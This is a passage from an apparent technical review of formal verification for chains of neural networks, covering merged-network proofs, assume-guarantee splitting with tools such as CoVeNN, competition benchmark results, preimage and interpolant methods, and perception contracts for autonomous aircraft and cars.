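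Rounding probably also undoes the braking. If one step of braking removes less than 0.3 metres per second, the speeds reached from the slowest cell still overlap that cell. The next step then starts from the cell's full range of speeds, so the car never stops in the analysis. Two steps without rounding in between may be enough to stop it, which would explain why the two-step method can prove this cell safe.

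With fewer decisions per second, the car is slightly worse at braking but much easier to verify. At five per second, simulations found 4.4 per cent more unsafe cells than at 20, while the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7 to 3.5 per cent. The table suggests that the time between roundings matters most. Over a tenth of a second, 384 cells are proved safe with two steps at 20 decisions per second, and 390 with one step at 10 per second. For a fifth of a second, the figures are 2,892 and 2,859. The transformer controller gives nearly the same counts as the convolutional one at the same frequency, so the grid seems to limit these proofs more than the networks do.

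Choosing a controller's frequency on this basis would be a mistake, because a slower controller is a little less safe. The undecided cells at 20 decisions per second are mostly due to the verification method, not the car.

The proofs cover hardly any variation in the scenery, a limitation that deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Each latent variable stays within ±0.01, but the generator learned to draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. A single variable falls that close to zero less than one per cent of the time, and all four do so about four times in a billion. The taxiing proof, by contrast, covered most of its generator's range. The study does show that a verifier can handle a closed loop with transformer layers, which nobody had managed before, but it is much weaker evidence that this car would brake safely in front of vehicles that look different from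 one another. Cai and colleagues list wider latent ranges among the problems that will need better methods.

### The cGAN benchmark

The same group at Stony Brook University proposed the cGAN benchmark mentioned earlier. The network that estimates the distance to the generated vehicle is the generator's discriminator. It takes the image and returns a score for how real the image looks and a predicted distance. The specification uses only the distance. The benchmark therefore checks whether the generated image shows the vehicle at the requested distance, as measured by a network that was trained alongside the generator. Neither network controls anything, so the benchmark tests the verification of merged chains, not a driving system.

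The networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. Some use convolutional layers and others use a vision transformer. The images are 32 × 32 or 64 × 64. The merged network always has five inputs, each restricted to a small range.

Ladner and colleagues describe the 2026 edition, in which the benchmark has eight networks and 21 instances, with a total time limit of six hours, or about 17 minutes per instance on average. All 13 tools in that competition except ACT and Bright entered the benchmark. When the benchmark first appeared, six of the seven competing tools entered it, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023).

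The table gives the 2025 results from Kaulen and colleagues and the 2024 results from *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024). There were 21 instances each year.

| Verifier | 2025: proved | 2025: counterexamples | 2024: proved | 2024: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 9 | 12 | 8 | 13 |
| PyRAT | 9 | 12 | 8 | 13 |
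| NeuralSAT | 9 | 12 | 8 | 0 (11 penalties) |
| SobolBox | 9 | 10 | – | – |
| nnenum | 7 | 10 | 6 | 11 |
| NNV | 5 | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| Marabou | – | – | 0 | 13 |

SobolBox is unsound, so its nine "proved" answers are not proofs, although they drew no penalty. NeuralSAT's 2024 score probably understates its performance. It proved as many instances as the winners, but 11 penalties took it to −1,570 points. On the ACAS Xu benchmark that year, it also proved nearly everything, but it received no credit for any counterexample and collected 46 penalties. This suggests a fault in how it reported counterexamples rather than false proofs. Marabou found all 13 counterexamples but proved nothing.

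The three best verifiers of 2025 could handle even the largest of these networks. On the competition's ViT benchmark, whose image classifiers have only about 70,000 parameters, the best sound result that year was 125 out of 200 instances. The comparison is not quite fair because the proposers had removed the easy instances, but the number of inputs surely matters too. Each ViT query lets 3,072 inputs vary independently, while each cGAN query varies only five. A very large merged network can still be tractable if it has few inputs and their ranges are small.

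The LinearizeNN benchmark uses the merged taxiing network. Five sound verifiers solved all 60 of its instances in 2025, so a single steering decision in this network is no longer hard to verify.

### Where merging stops working

A closed loop needs the same analysis in thousands of cells, and the cost per cell rises quickly with the size of the network. Cai and colleagues give total computing times, added up over machines with different hardware:

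| System | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | 51 h | 3,955 h | – |
| Braking, convolutional | 125 h | 169 h | 374 h |
| Braking, transformer | 2,631 h | 3,113 h | 3,609 h |

The transformer version takes about 21 times as long as the convolutional one for a single step, even though its images are only 32 pixels wide, and the three-step analysis adds up to 150 days. These figures are for systems with only two state variables. With 100 divisions per variable, adding a third variable would increase the number of cells from 10,000 to a million.

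Unsupported layers are a more abrupt limit. A merged network needs one verifier that can handle every operation in it, so a single unsupported function can block the whole proof. Katz and colleagues had to replace a good generator with a simpler imitation for this reason. Cai and colleagues had two ways of adding the rule of motion, but they could not use bound propagation for the aircraft because of the tangent in its rule, or exact analysis for the car because its networks were too large and used functions other than ReLU. A car that steers, with the same kind of networks, would have had both problems. Support has since improved but remains uneven. In 2026, Bright still accepted only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs, and Agate could not handle operations whose output shape depends on the input.

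Unrolling soon becomes impractical because every extra step adds another copy of the generator, the controller and the rule of motion, along with new latent variables. In the taxiing example, the second step made the analysis 77 times slower. This is roughly what one would expect from exact analysis, where the phases of the second copy can multiply those of the first. Bound propagation scaled better in the car example, where going from one step to three only tripled the time for the convolutional version. But the aircraft's reachable set took 26 seconds to settle, with one steering decision per second, so covering that period without any rounding would take 26 copies of each component and 54 inputs. Cai and colleagues stopped at two steps for the aircraft and three for the car.

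## How is a goal for the chain split into goals for its parts?

Merging stops working when the merged network no longer fits in the verifier's memory, or when every extra copy multiplies the running time. The other main approach is to verify the networks one at a time and connect the results through an intermediate condition on the interface between them. One proves that f satisfies this condition, then assumes it when checking g. Together, the two results prove the specification for the whole chain, and no verifier has to load both networks at once.

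### The sequential rule

Let I be any condition on the interface. The rule is:

if f(x) meets I for every x that meets A,

and g(v) meets G for every v that meets I,

then g(f(x)) meets G for every x that meets A.

To prove this, let x be any input that meets A. Then f(x) meets I by the check on f, so setting v = f(x) in the check on g shows that g(f(x)) meets G.

This is the simplest case of assume-guarantee reasoning, which computer scientists have applied to large programs for more than four decades. Each check is an ordinary query about a single network. A chain of K networks needs K checks and K − 1 intermediate conditions, one at each join.

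If the specification is true, a suitable I always exists. Let I be the image of A under f, which is the set of all f(x) for allowed x. The check on f then holds by definition. The check on g also holds, because every v in I equals f(x) for some allowed x, so g(v) = g(f(x)), which meets G because the specification is true. If the specification is false, no I can pass both checks, because passing both implies that the specification is true.

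The image is the smallest set that works, and the largest is the preimage of G under g, which contains every v for which g(v) satisfies G. An intermediate condition passes both checks exactly when it contains the image and lies inside the preimage. The image itself is rarely simple enough to write down and check, so the hard part is finding a set between the two that is.

A person can guess the condition I, or a program can learn it from data. The proof is valid either way, as long as a sound verifier confirms both checks. If somebody retrains f, they can reuse the condition and only need to rerun the check on f.

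### Repairing the |x| proof

In the |x| chain, the box at the interface was too loose because it contains the pair (1, 1), which f never produces. One repair is to choose a better shape:

a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0, a + b ≤ 1.

This is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The check on f passes because a and b are ReLU outputs, so neither is negative, and their sum is |x|, which is at most 1. The check on g passes because ReLU(a + b) is at most 1 whenever a + b is. The specification therefore holds.

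Here the exact image is the two sides of the triangle that lie along the axes, and the preimage is the whole half-plane a + b ≤ 1. The triangle contains the image and lies inside the preimage, as it must. The example makes the method look a little better than it is, because g only adds a and b and applies a ReLU, so checking a + b ≤ 1 for f is nearly the original problem. A split saves work only if each network's check is a substantial part of the verification.

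The other repair keeps boxes but splits the input range at 0. For x between 0 and 1, f's outputs lie in the box 0 ≤ a ≤ 1, b = 0, and for x between −1 and 0, they lie in the box a = 0, 0 ≤ b ≤ 1. The sum a + b is at most 1 in both boxes, so g passes on both. The two halves cover every allowed x, so applying the rule to each half proves the specification.

Splitting at 0 also works for the variant in which g outputs the smaller of a and b, as it did for the merged network. But the number of pieces doubles with each additional input that one has to split.

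### How CoVeNN searches for a condition

Duong and colleagues' tool, CoVeNN, automates the search. It calls an existing verifier, either NeuralSAT or α,β-CROWN, and always uses boxes as intermediate conditions. Their worked example is a small network with two inputs, where −2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, and the specification requires the output y₁ to exceed y₂. Suppose the verifier runs out of memory on the whole network.

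CoVeNN first chooses where to cut, based on four preferences. Cuts should be at the input of a layer, because existing verifiers handle the resulting pieces well. Few numbers should cross each cut, so that the condition has fewer entries. Cuts should be late, which Duong and colleagues expect to give more precise conditions. The pieces should be as large as the verifier can manage, so that there are few of them. In the example, CoVeNN makes one cut, crossed by two numbers, p and q.

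The verifier then computes a coarse box for the output of the first piece:

−5 ≤ p ≤ 5, −10 ≤ q ≤ 10.

This box automatically passes the check on the first piece because a sound verifier derived it. If the second piece met the specification on the whole box, CoVeNN would stop here with a proof, but in the example the box is too loose for that.

So CoVeNN looks for a lower limit on how small the box could be. It uses gradients to search for allowed inputs that make each of p and q as small or as large as possible, and gets

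−2 ≤ p ≤ 2, −4 ≤ q ≤ 4.

The network reaches these extremes, so no valid box can be smaller. The sampled box is probably not valid, since the search may have missed inputs that give more extreme values of p or q.

Next it guesses a box between the two. If a number has sampled limits L_s and U_s and coarse limits L_c and U_c, the new limits are

L = L_s − F(L_s − L_c) and U = U_s + F(U_c − U_s).

The factor F is 0 for the sampled box and 1 for the coarse one, and the experiments used 1/3 and 1/2. To save time, CoVeNN does this only for a fixed number of interface entries, choosing those with the widest ranges. The guess in the example is −3 ≤ p ≤ 3, −5 ≤ q ≤ 5. (No single F gives both ranges, so the numbers are only illustrative.)

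The verifier now tries to prove each new limit, and this is the cleverest step, because a failed attempt is still useful. Suppose it can't prove p ≤ 3 but can prove that p exceeds 3 by at most 1. Then it has proved p ≤ 4. CoVeNN loosens the failed limit to the value that the verifier did establish, so the box is valid again and often still tighter than the coarse one. In the example this gives

−4 ≤ p ≤ 4, −7 ≤ q ≤ 7.

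The second piece meets the specification on this box, which completes the proof. If it had not, CoVeNN would have started another round from the improved box, within the limit of four rounds or one hour.

Duong and colleagues' slides mark the check on the second piece with a cross for the coarse box, the sampled box and the guess. The crosses for the sampled box and the guess presumably mean that CoVeNN had no proof to use until the check on the first piece succeeded. They cannot mean that the second piece breaks the specification there, because both boxes lie inside the one that finally passes.

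This search can't help with the |x| chain, because the coarse box and the sampled box at its interface are the same, with a and b each running from 0 to 1, so there is nothing to interpolate. A tool that cut the chain there and used only boxes would answer "unknown" after any number of rounds, unless it also split the input range. CoVeNN cuts as little as it can, so it would pass this tiny chain to the verifier whole and get a proof.

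### What CoVeNN proved

The published version, which Duong and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, reports results on seven networks with 20 robustness properties each, or 140 problems in total. Four of the networks are ResNets, image classifiers made of blocks that each have a shortcut carrying the block's input past it. The other three are variational autoencoders. The tool ran on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The table gives the number of properties proved for each network, and a dash means the tool ran out of memory or time on all 20.

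| Network | Layers | Pieces | CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | CoVeNN with α,β-CROWN | CoVeNN with NeuralSAT, no refinement | NeuralSAT alone | α,β-CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, base | 20 | 1–2 | 20 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 2 | 19 | – | – | – | – |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 2 | 5 | 6 | – | – | – |
| ResNet, 6 blocks | 20 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| ResNet, 12 blocks | 38 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | – | – |
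| ResNet, 18 blocks | 56 | 2 | 18 | 17 | 9 | – | – |
| ResNet, 36 blocks | 110 | 3 | 13 | 13 | 13 | – | – |
| Total | | | 95 | 59 | 45 | 14 | 11 |

The largest network has 110 layers and about a million neurons. Neither verifier alone could prove any of its 20 properties, but CoVeNN proved 13 of them by cutting the network into three pieces.

Most of the difference comes from memory use. In a separate test, Duong and colleagues ran the tools on ResNets of increasing size, with ten properties for each. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT handled networks of up to nine blocks but ran out of memory at 12. CoVeNN finished at 36 blocks and proved six of the ten properties at that size.

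CoVeNN's headline figure of nearly seven times as many proofs depends on the graphics card's memory and the choice of problems. Duong and colleagues deliberately chose networks beyond the reach of existing verifiers. On the six-block ResNet, which those verifiers could handle alone, CoVeNN made no cuts and gained nothing. More memory might have helped the other tools, but they would probably still have needed a lot of computing resources. When Duong and colleagues moved the failed problems to the main processor, with 128 GB of memory, either the operating system killed the runs or a single pass of bound computation took over half an hour.

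Refining the boxes raised the total number of proofs from 45 to 95, but the gain varied between networks. On the base autoencoder, it narrowed the ranges of 91 per cent of the neurons at the cut by 31 per cent, and the number of proofs rose from three to 20. On the 18-block ResNet, it narrowed the ranges of only 6 per cent of the neurons, by about 5 per cent, yet the number of proofs doubled, so the coarse boxes there must have been only slightly too loose. It added no proofs on the ResNets with 12 and 36 blocks.

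The number of neurons CoVeNN tightens per round also affects how many problems it solves. It solved 83 with 64 neurons per round, 95 with 128, and only 91 or 92 with 256, because the extra checks used up the time. The choice of F made little difference.

The gap between the two versions of CoVeNN comes almost entirely from the autoencoders. On the four ResNets, CoVeNN proved 51 properties with NeuralSAT and 49 with α,β-CROWN. Duong and colleagues suspect that α,β-CROWN did badly on the autoencoders because several of its heuristics don't support transposed convolutions, the layers a decoder uses to enlarge an image.

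Most of this evidence comes from splitting single networks, but an autoencoder is naturally a chain of an encoder and a decoder. CoVeNN with NeuralSAT proved 44 of the 60 autoencoder properties, each requiring the rebuilt image to stay close to the original when the input changes slightly. This is encouraging because nobody had to specify what the latent variables mean. However, the autoencoders have only 10,000 to 39,000 parameters, and on the deep autoencoder, refinement was still running at the time limit for 15 of the 20 properties. The results also give only the number of pieces, so the cuts may not all have been between the encoder and the decoder.

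CoVeNN returns only "proved" or "unknown". If the check on g fails at some vector v in the box, v may be a vector that f never produces, like (1, 1) in the |x| chain, so the failure doesn't refute the specification. The simplest way to look for a real counterexample is to run the whole chain on many inputs, which takes much less memory than a proof. No tool in the study found a counterexample to any of the 140 properties. At least one tool proved 98 of them, and the other 42 could be true or false.

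### Learning a condition from data

CoVeNN computes its boxes from bounds. An older approach is to run the network on many examples and look for a pattern at the interface that correlates with good outputs. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) recorded which ReLUs in a layer were active and trained a decision tree to predict the output from this record. Each path through the tree is a candidate condition, for example that the third neuron is active and the seventh is not. A verifier then checks whether the condition guarantees the predicted output.

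They tried this on an ACAS Xu network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, using a pattern in the fifth layer as the intermediate condition. The specification required the advisory "clear of conflict" for a certain range of distant intruders. The verifier Reluplex took 31 minutes to prove it directly. With the split, it took five minutes to show that the pattern guarantees the advisory and two to show that every allowed input produces the pattern. Learning the patterns took about another 45 seconds per layer. The learned pattern was too weak at first, and the team had to fix the state of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons before the proof succeeded.

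The approach failed on two harder specifications because no single pattern covered all the allowed inputs. The best pattern covered 5,276 of the 7,618 relevant training inputs for one specification and 256 of 441 for the other. The team instead divided the inputs into regions and checked them in parallel. This was useful because Reluplex had not solved one of these specifications after 12 hours, while the longest parallel job took just over two. But this method splits the input range and no longer uses the sequential rule.

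On/off patterns can't express the condition that the |x| chain needs, because "a is active and b is inactive" puts no upper limit on a. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a newer version of the tool, in which the decision tree can compare each neuron's value with a learned threshold. This could produce the rule "a ≤ 1 and b ≤ 0" and its mirror image, which contain the two boxes from the second repair.

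If the verifier can't confirm a rule on the whole region around its supporting examples, Prophecy first narrows the layer's values to those of a single example, and then narrows the network's input in the same way. The last attempt always succeeds, but it proves almost nothing because it covers only one input. The check on g also requires a result about the later layers alone, which Prophecy doesn't automatically provide because it limits the network's input while checking the rule.

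One can also take the condition from data without proving that f meets it. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) did this for a network from Audi that reads a camera image and computes the next point a car should drive to. They recorded the values of neurons near the output on images from a stretch of German motorway, and used the range between each neuron's smallest and largest values as the condition. They then verified only the layers after those neurons. The proof applies only while every neuron stays within its recorded range, so the car would need a monitor to raise a warning whenever one leaves it.

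Boxes were often too coarse here as well, so they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. With this they proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right. They couldn't prove that it never suggests going straight on, and they suspect that the network itself is to blame. (A second learned network decided whether the road bends right, so the proof inherits its mistakes.)

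A method of this kind can find only the types of relation it was designed to record. Recording differences wouldn't have helped with the |x| chain, because a − b ranges from −1 to 1 and the troublesome pair (1, 1), with a difference of 0, would still be allowed. Recording sums would give a + b ≤ 1 and hence the triangle.

### Working backwards from the output

The preimage of G under g is the set of inputs that g maps into G, so one could compute it and then check whether f's outputs always fall inside it. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that computing the preimage exactly is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. Counting solutions is, as far as anyone knows, harder than finding one, so practical methods approximate the preimage.

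For a chain, the approximation must lie inside the preimage, because every vector in it has to be safe for g. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) uses the linear bounds described earlier. It writes G as a requirement that some score be at least 0, then computes a linear function that never exceeds the score. Wherever that function is at least 0, the score is too, so those vectors belong to the preimage.

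In the |x| chain, the score is 1 − g(a, b). The method starts from the box that f provides, where a and b are between 0 and 1. The sum a + b is never negative there, so g's ReLU is always active and the score is 1 − a − b. Requiring the score to be at least 0 gives a + b ≤ 1. Together with the box, this constraint defines the triangle from the first repair, which the method finds without human insight.

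In larger networks one linear bound is usually too loose, so the methods split the region and collect a union of safe pieces. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) computes an inner and an outer approximation at the same time. According to the paper's comparison, the earlier method INVPROP computes only outer approximations, and PREMAP computes either kind but needs a separate run for each. For each piece, BernBRS computes an upper and a lower bound on the output. It keeps the piece if even the worst value is acceptable, discards it if even the best value is not, and otherwise splits it where doing so is likely to shrink the gap between the bounds most. Splitting p neurons at once could create 3^p pieces, but BernBRS creates at most 2p + 1.

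BernBRS works only for networks whose neurons apply a certain kind of polynomial instead of a ReLU. Albool and Shoukry ran it on networks of this kind that approximate a simulated running robot with its controller, and part of a small language model. The guarantees cover the approximations, and Albool and Shoukry used only experiments to test how the approximations relate to the originals.

An outer approximation is also useful in chains if it is computed for the set of inputs that g maps to bad outputs. Every vector outside the approximation is safe for g, so the chain is safe if all of f's outputs lie outside it.

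These methods all try to cover as much of the preimage as possible, which may be wasted effort in a chain, because f's outputs may fall in only a small part of the preimage. Starting from a box around f's outputs, as in the |x| example, avoids some of the waste. According to *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025), sound methods also have to keep sampling to estimate how much they have covered, which can limit the size of network they can handle. The paper proposes an alternative whose guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. A chain could still use the result as a guess for I, because a sound verifier can then check the guess against g.

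### Extracting a condition from a proof

Logicians have a general theorem about intermediate conditions. Suppose that two formulas cannot both be true. Craig's theorem, as *NIL* (2019) gives it, guarantees a third formula, called an interpolant, that follows from the first, contradicts the second, and mentions only symbols that the two share. For a chain, let the formulas be:

- x meets A, and v = f(x);
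- z = g(v), and z breaks G.

If the specification holds, the two formulas contradict each other and share only the variables in v. An interpolant is therefore a condition on the interface that f always meets and that rules out bad outputs from g, as the sequential rule requires.

A program can extract an interpolant from a proof that the formulas contradict each other. In the |x| chain with x between 0 and 1, the formula for f gives a = x, b = 0 and x ≤ 1, which add up to a + b ≤ 1. The formula for g and the bad output requires a + b > 1, which contradicts this. The interpolant is a + b ≤ 1, the part of the proof that came from f.

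The catch is that one must first prove the contradiction, and so the specification of the whole chain. An interpolant from such a proof comes too late to help with it, although it could still save work when somebody retrains f. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, get round this by building the condition up from many small proofs. Their networks use only the values −1 and 1 between blocks of layers, so the interface is a string of bits. Their procedure is a loop:

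1. Find an allowed input x and compute the interface vector v that it produces.
2. Check whether the rest of the network gives a bad output on v. If it does, x is a real counterexample.
3. If it doesn't, find which bits of v were enough to make the output acceptable. Every vector with those bits is harmless, so exclude them all and return to step 1.

If no allowed input produces a vector outside the excluded sets, the specification holds and the union of those sets is a valid intermediate condition. Unlike CoVeNN, this loop can disprove the specification as well as prove it, because every v it checks comes from an actual input.

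Narodytska and colleagues compared the loop with giving the whole network to the same kind of solver. They tested 200 images for each combination of three digit-image sets and three perturbation sizes, with a limit of five minutes per image. The loop solved 1,559 of the 1,800 problems, and the direct method solved 1,528. The loop did better on rotated digits and on most problems with cluttered backgrounds, but worse on plain digits. It was usually faster on the problems it solved. Splitting this network therefore helped only slightly, perhaps because the network was still small enough for the solver to handle whole.

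Interpolants also exist for networks with ordinary real-valued ReLUs. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) start from one example, prove the trivial fact that the network classifies it as it does, and extract an interpolant from the proof. The interpolant describes a region of examples that all get the same classification. Unlike a box, which bounds each feature separately, this region can relate features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol level in a network that predicts heart attacks.

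Extraction took about 0.04 seconds for the heart attack network, which has 50 hidden neurons, and about ten seconds for a digit classifier with 200. It is this fast because the starting point fixes every input. A proof for a large set of inputs would be much harder. The algorithms gave very different results on the digits. One returned nothing beyond the original image, three others returned formulas with 209 inequalities on average, and a fifth returned formulas with about 67,000. Most attempts to simplify these formulas hit the time limit.

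Labbaf and colleagues apply their method to a network's input, but one could also apply it to g, with the interface as the input, to find the harmless regions for a loop like the one for binarized networks. The loop would take longer to finish with a real-valued interface, because the regions have to be large enough that a manageable number of them cover everything f produces.

### Keeping track of the input

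A condition on the interface alone doesn't record which x produced v. This is a problem when G compares the final output with the input, as in the LinearizeNN benchmark, but not when G concerns only the output. In *Modular Verification of Neural Networks*, Kern and Teuber outline a more general split for a student research project. One condition relates x to v, the other relates v to the final output z, and together they must imply the required relation between x and z.

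For the |x| chain, suppose we want to prove that the output z is never less than x. A condition on a and b alone can't prove this for all x at once, because it doesn't include x. But f satisfies a ≥ x and b ≥ 0, and g satisfies z ≥ a + b, because a ReLU never lowers its input. Together, these give z ≥ a + b ≥ x. A verifier could check the condition on f by giving f an extra output equal to x, much as the LinearizeNN benchmark does for its merged network.

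## How is the goal split when one network perceives and the next part acts?

When a perception network passes a position, angle or class to a controller, people can write the intermediate condition themselves or compute it from the controller.

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) gives an early example, an emergency braking system. A network classifies the traffic light in a camera image, and the brakes respond to the class. The goal is that the car stops within three seconds whenever the light is red. This goal is split into two contracts. The brakes must stop the car within three seconds whenever the class is "red", and the network must output "red" whenever the light is red. A model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, can check the brakes' contract. The network's contract is harder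 to check because no formula describes pictures of red lights. The paper proposes finding clusters of training images with the same label, then proving that the network gives that label to every image within some distance of a cluster's centre. The car needs a fallback for all other images.

Some of the perception network's mistakes matter more than others. Mistaking a green light for a yellow one may be tolerable, but mistaking red for green is not. So it helps to know which mistakes the controller can tolerate.

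The one-number system from the Lyapunov example shows what the answer looks like. There the next state was x − 0.5x. Suppose the controller sees only an estimate e, so that the next state is x − 0.5e, and the goal is to keep the state between −1 and 1. A little algebra gives the condition on e:

2x − 2 ≤ e ≤ 2x + 2.

At x = 0, the estimate can be wrong by up to 2 in either direction. At x = 1, it can be too high by up to 3 but too low by only 1, because a negative estimate would move the state past the boundary. The tolerance depends on the true state, so the condition has to relate x to e, much as Kern and Teuber's more general split does.

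One can start from the controller and compute the whole set of acceptable estimates, or start from the perception network, measure its errors, and check that they fit inside the set.

### Backward from the controller

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) starts from the controller. Its example is another taxiing aircraft, where TaxiNet, a 24-layer network, estimates the distance from the centre line and the heading error. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

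They write claims as triples ⟨A, M, P⟩. The triple is true if every system that contains the component M and satisfies the assumption A also has the property P. Let M₁ be the controller and the aircraft's motion, and M₂ the camera and the network. The sequential rule from the previous section then becomes:

if ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ‖ M₂, P⟩.

Here "true" stands for no assumption at all, and M₁ ‖ M₂ is the two components running together.

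The weakest assumption is the A that a perception system satisfies exactly when it keeps the aircraft safe. It plays the same role as the preimage of G under g, except that it constrains whole sequences of estimates, because the aircraft moves between one estimate and the next.

To compute it, Păsăreanu and colleagues need a finite model. The coarsest version has three positions (left, centre, right), three headings (left, straight, right) and three commands (turn left, go straight, turn right). They first check that the aircraft is safe when every estimate is correct, which it is. The construction then goes as follows:

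1. Let the estimates take any value, however wrong, and add an error state for violations of P. Hide every event except those at the interface.
2. Work backwards from the error state. If the aircraft can reach it from some state without a further estimate, perception can no longer help, so that state counts as an error too.
3. Merge states that the visible events cannot tell apart. A merged state counts as an error if any of its members does.
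4. Allow any sequence of events that the model never produces, since it can do no harm.
5. Delete the error state and every transition into it. The remaining sequences are the weakest assumption.

Suppose the aircraft is on the right and pointing right. Going straight or turning right leads to an error, so it has to turn left. The controller turns left for three of the nine possible estimates: in the centre pointing right, on the right pointing straight, and on the right pointing right. The network may output any of these, even though only the last is correct. If the aircraft is on the right but pointing straight, six of the nine estimates are acceptable, because only a right turn leads to an error.

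The paper calls rules of this kind local specifications. Each one concerns a single image, so a tester does not need a whole sequence. They are somewhat stricter than the weakest assumption, so a network that obeys all of them also satisfies that assumption. The project's industrial partner uses them to help work out requirements for the network.

The aircraft doesn't know its true position at run time, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also compute an assumption about the estimates alone. A monitor can check this assumption and stop the system when an estimate violates it. Leaving out the true positions makes the assumption stricter, and for some systems it would allow no estimates at all. In this case the assumption is usable and small. With three positions, the model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states and the assumption has seven. With 101 positions, the model has 92,709 states and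 the assumption has 301, and the computation takes 82 seconds on a laptop.

In every version tested, the assumption has exactly two fewer states than there are combinations of position and heading. This is probably because the monitor computes the true position by following the commands from a known start. It can do this because each command in the model has only one outcome. On a real taxiway, a gust of wind could move the aircraft in a way the monitor would not detect.

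The other half of the rule, ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, remains unproved. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a proof infeasible because TaxiNet is large and the camera and its surroundings are hard to model. The monitor takes the place of that proof, but on a long enough journey it will almost certainly stop the aircraft because some estimate will break the assumption.

### Forward from the network's errors

Unlike the weakest assumption, a perception contract takes account of the mistakes a particular network makes. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a condition on pairs of a true state and an estimate of it. For every pair it permits, the controller's response to the estimate must keep the system inside an invariant, a set of states that the system would never leave if its perception were perfect.

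In the one-number system, the invariant is the range from −1 to 1, and "e is within 0.5 of x" is a perception contract. The next state is then between 0.5x − 0.25 and 0.5x + 0.25, so it is always between −0.75 and 0.75. A useful contract includes all the errors the network actually makes and only errors that are tolerable. It lies between the image and the preimage, like any intermediate condition.

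(Others had similar ideas. Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, had already built approximations of perception from safety requirements, data and an analysis of the program that uses the estimates. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) treats perception contracts as a form of assume-guarantee reasoning, alongside work that attaches probabilities to the assumptions.)

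Astorga and colleagues' main theorem is that the real system is safe if three conditions hold. The controller must be safe with perfect perception in a model of the environment, the model must cover everything the real environment can do, and the real camera and network must satisfy the contract in every state the system reaches.

The method finds a contract by first running the network on images for which the true state is known, which gives pairs of a true state and the network's output. A learning program proposes a decision tree that permits all of these pairs. A verification engine then searches for a pair that the tree permits but that would take the system out of the invariant. If it finds one, the learner must propose a new tree that excludes it. The method was used on a vehicle that follows a lane and a farm robot that drives between rows of crops.

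One of the trees first tests whether the true distance, true heading, estimated distance and estimated heading add up to at least 0.163. Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such contracts by hand, and it is hard to disagree. People know what each number means, but they can't easily tell which combinations of errors are harmless, so a meaningful interface helps less than one might hope.

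People have to choose the invariant carefully. An invariant that requires the vehicle to always move closer to the centre line is easy to satisfy with perfect perception. With a real network, it fails near the line, where even a tiny error can put the vehicle on the wrong side. Astorga and colleagues therefore relaxed the invariant there, and the relaxed version still keeps the vehicle in its lane.

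### Landing by camera

A network's errors also depend on the light and the weather. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, search for the conditions under which a proof is possible. Their contract assigns each true state a ball of permitted estimates. Ordinary regression on sampled data gives the centre of the ball, and a second regression gives a radius large enough to cover a chosen share of the errors.

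The contract has to meet two requirements, which they call conformance and correctness. Conformance means that the real estimates fall inside the balls. Correctness means that the system stays safe whichever estimates from the balls it receives. Larger balls make conformance easier and correctness harder. Their algorithm, DaRePC, looks for a balance:

1. Sample states and environmental conditions, run the perception system, and fit a contract.
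2. Compute an over-approximation of the reachable set when the estimates can be anywhere in the balls.
3. If this set stays inside the safe region, stop with a proof. If at some moment it lies entirely outside, report a counterexample.
4. If it lies partly outside, split the starting states into smaller sets, discard conditions in which the estimates are far from the truth, and return to fitting a contract.

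The method was applied to a simulated aircraft that starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point, 120 metres up, and descends at 10 metres per second along a three-degree slope. A network finds key points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. The safe region is a series of rectangles that shrink towards the runway. The environmental conditions are the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

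For one set of starting states, DaRePC found a proof after 12 rounds. The contract contained 92.4 per cent of the sampled estimates, and the next section discusses the gap. In the conditions DaRePC kept, all 30 simulated landings met the requirement, although one strayed outside the computed reachable set. In the conditions it discarded, eight of ten simulated landings failed. For another set of starting states, DaRePC reported a counterexample, and all 30 simulations of that case failed.

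When ambient light is nearly normal, some sun angles cause glare that hides the key points, so the algorithm removed those combinations. At the same angles in dimmer ambient light, the sun makes up for the dimness and the system works well. A minimum brightness alone would not have excluded the glare.

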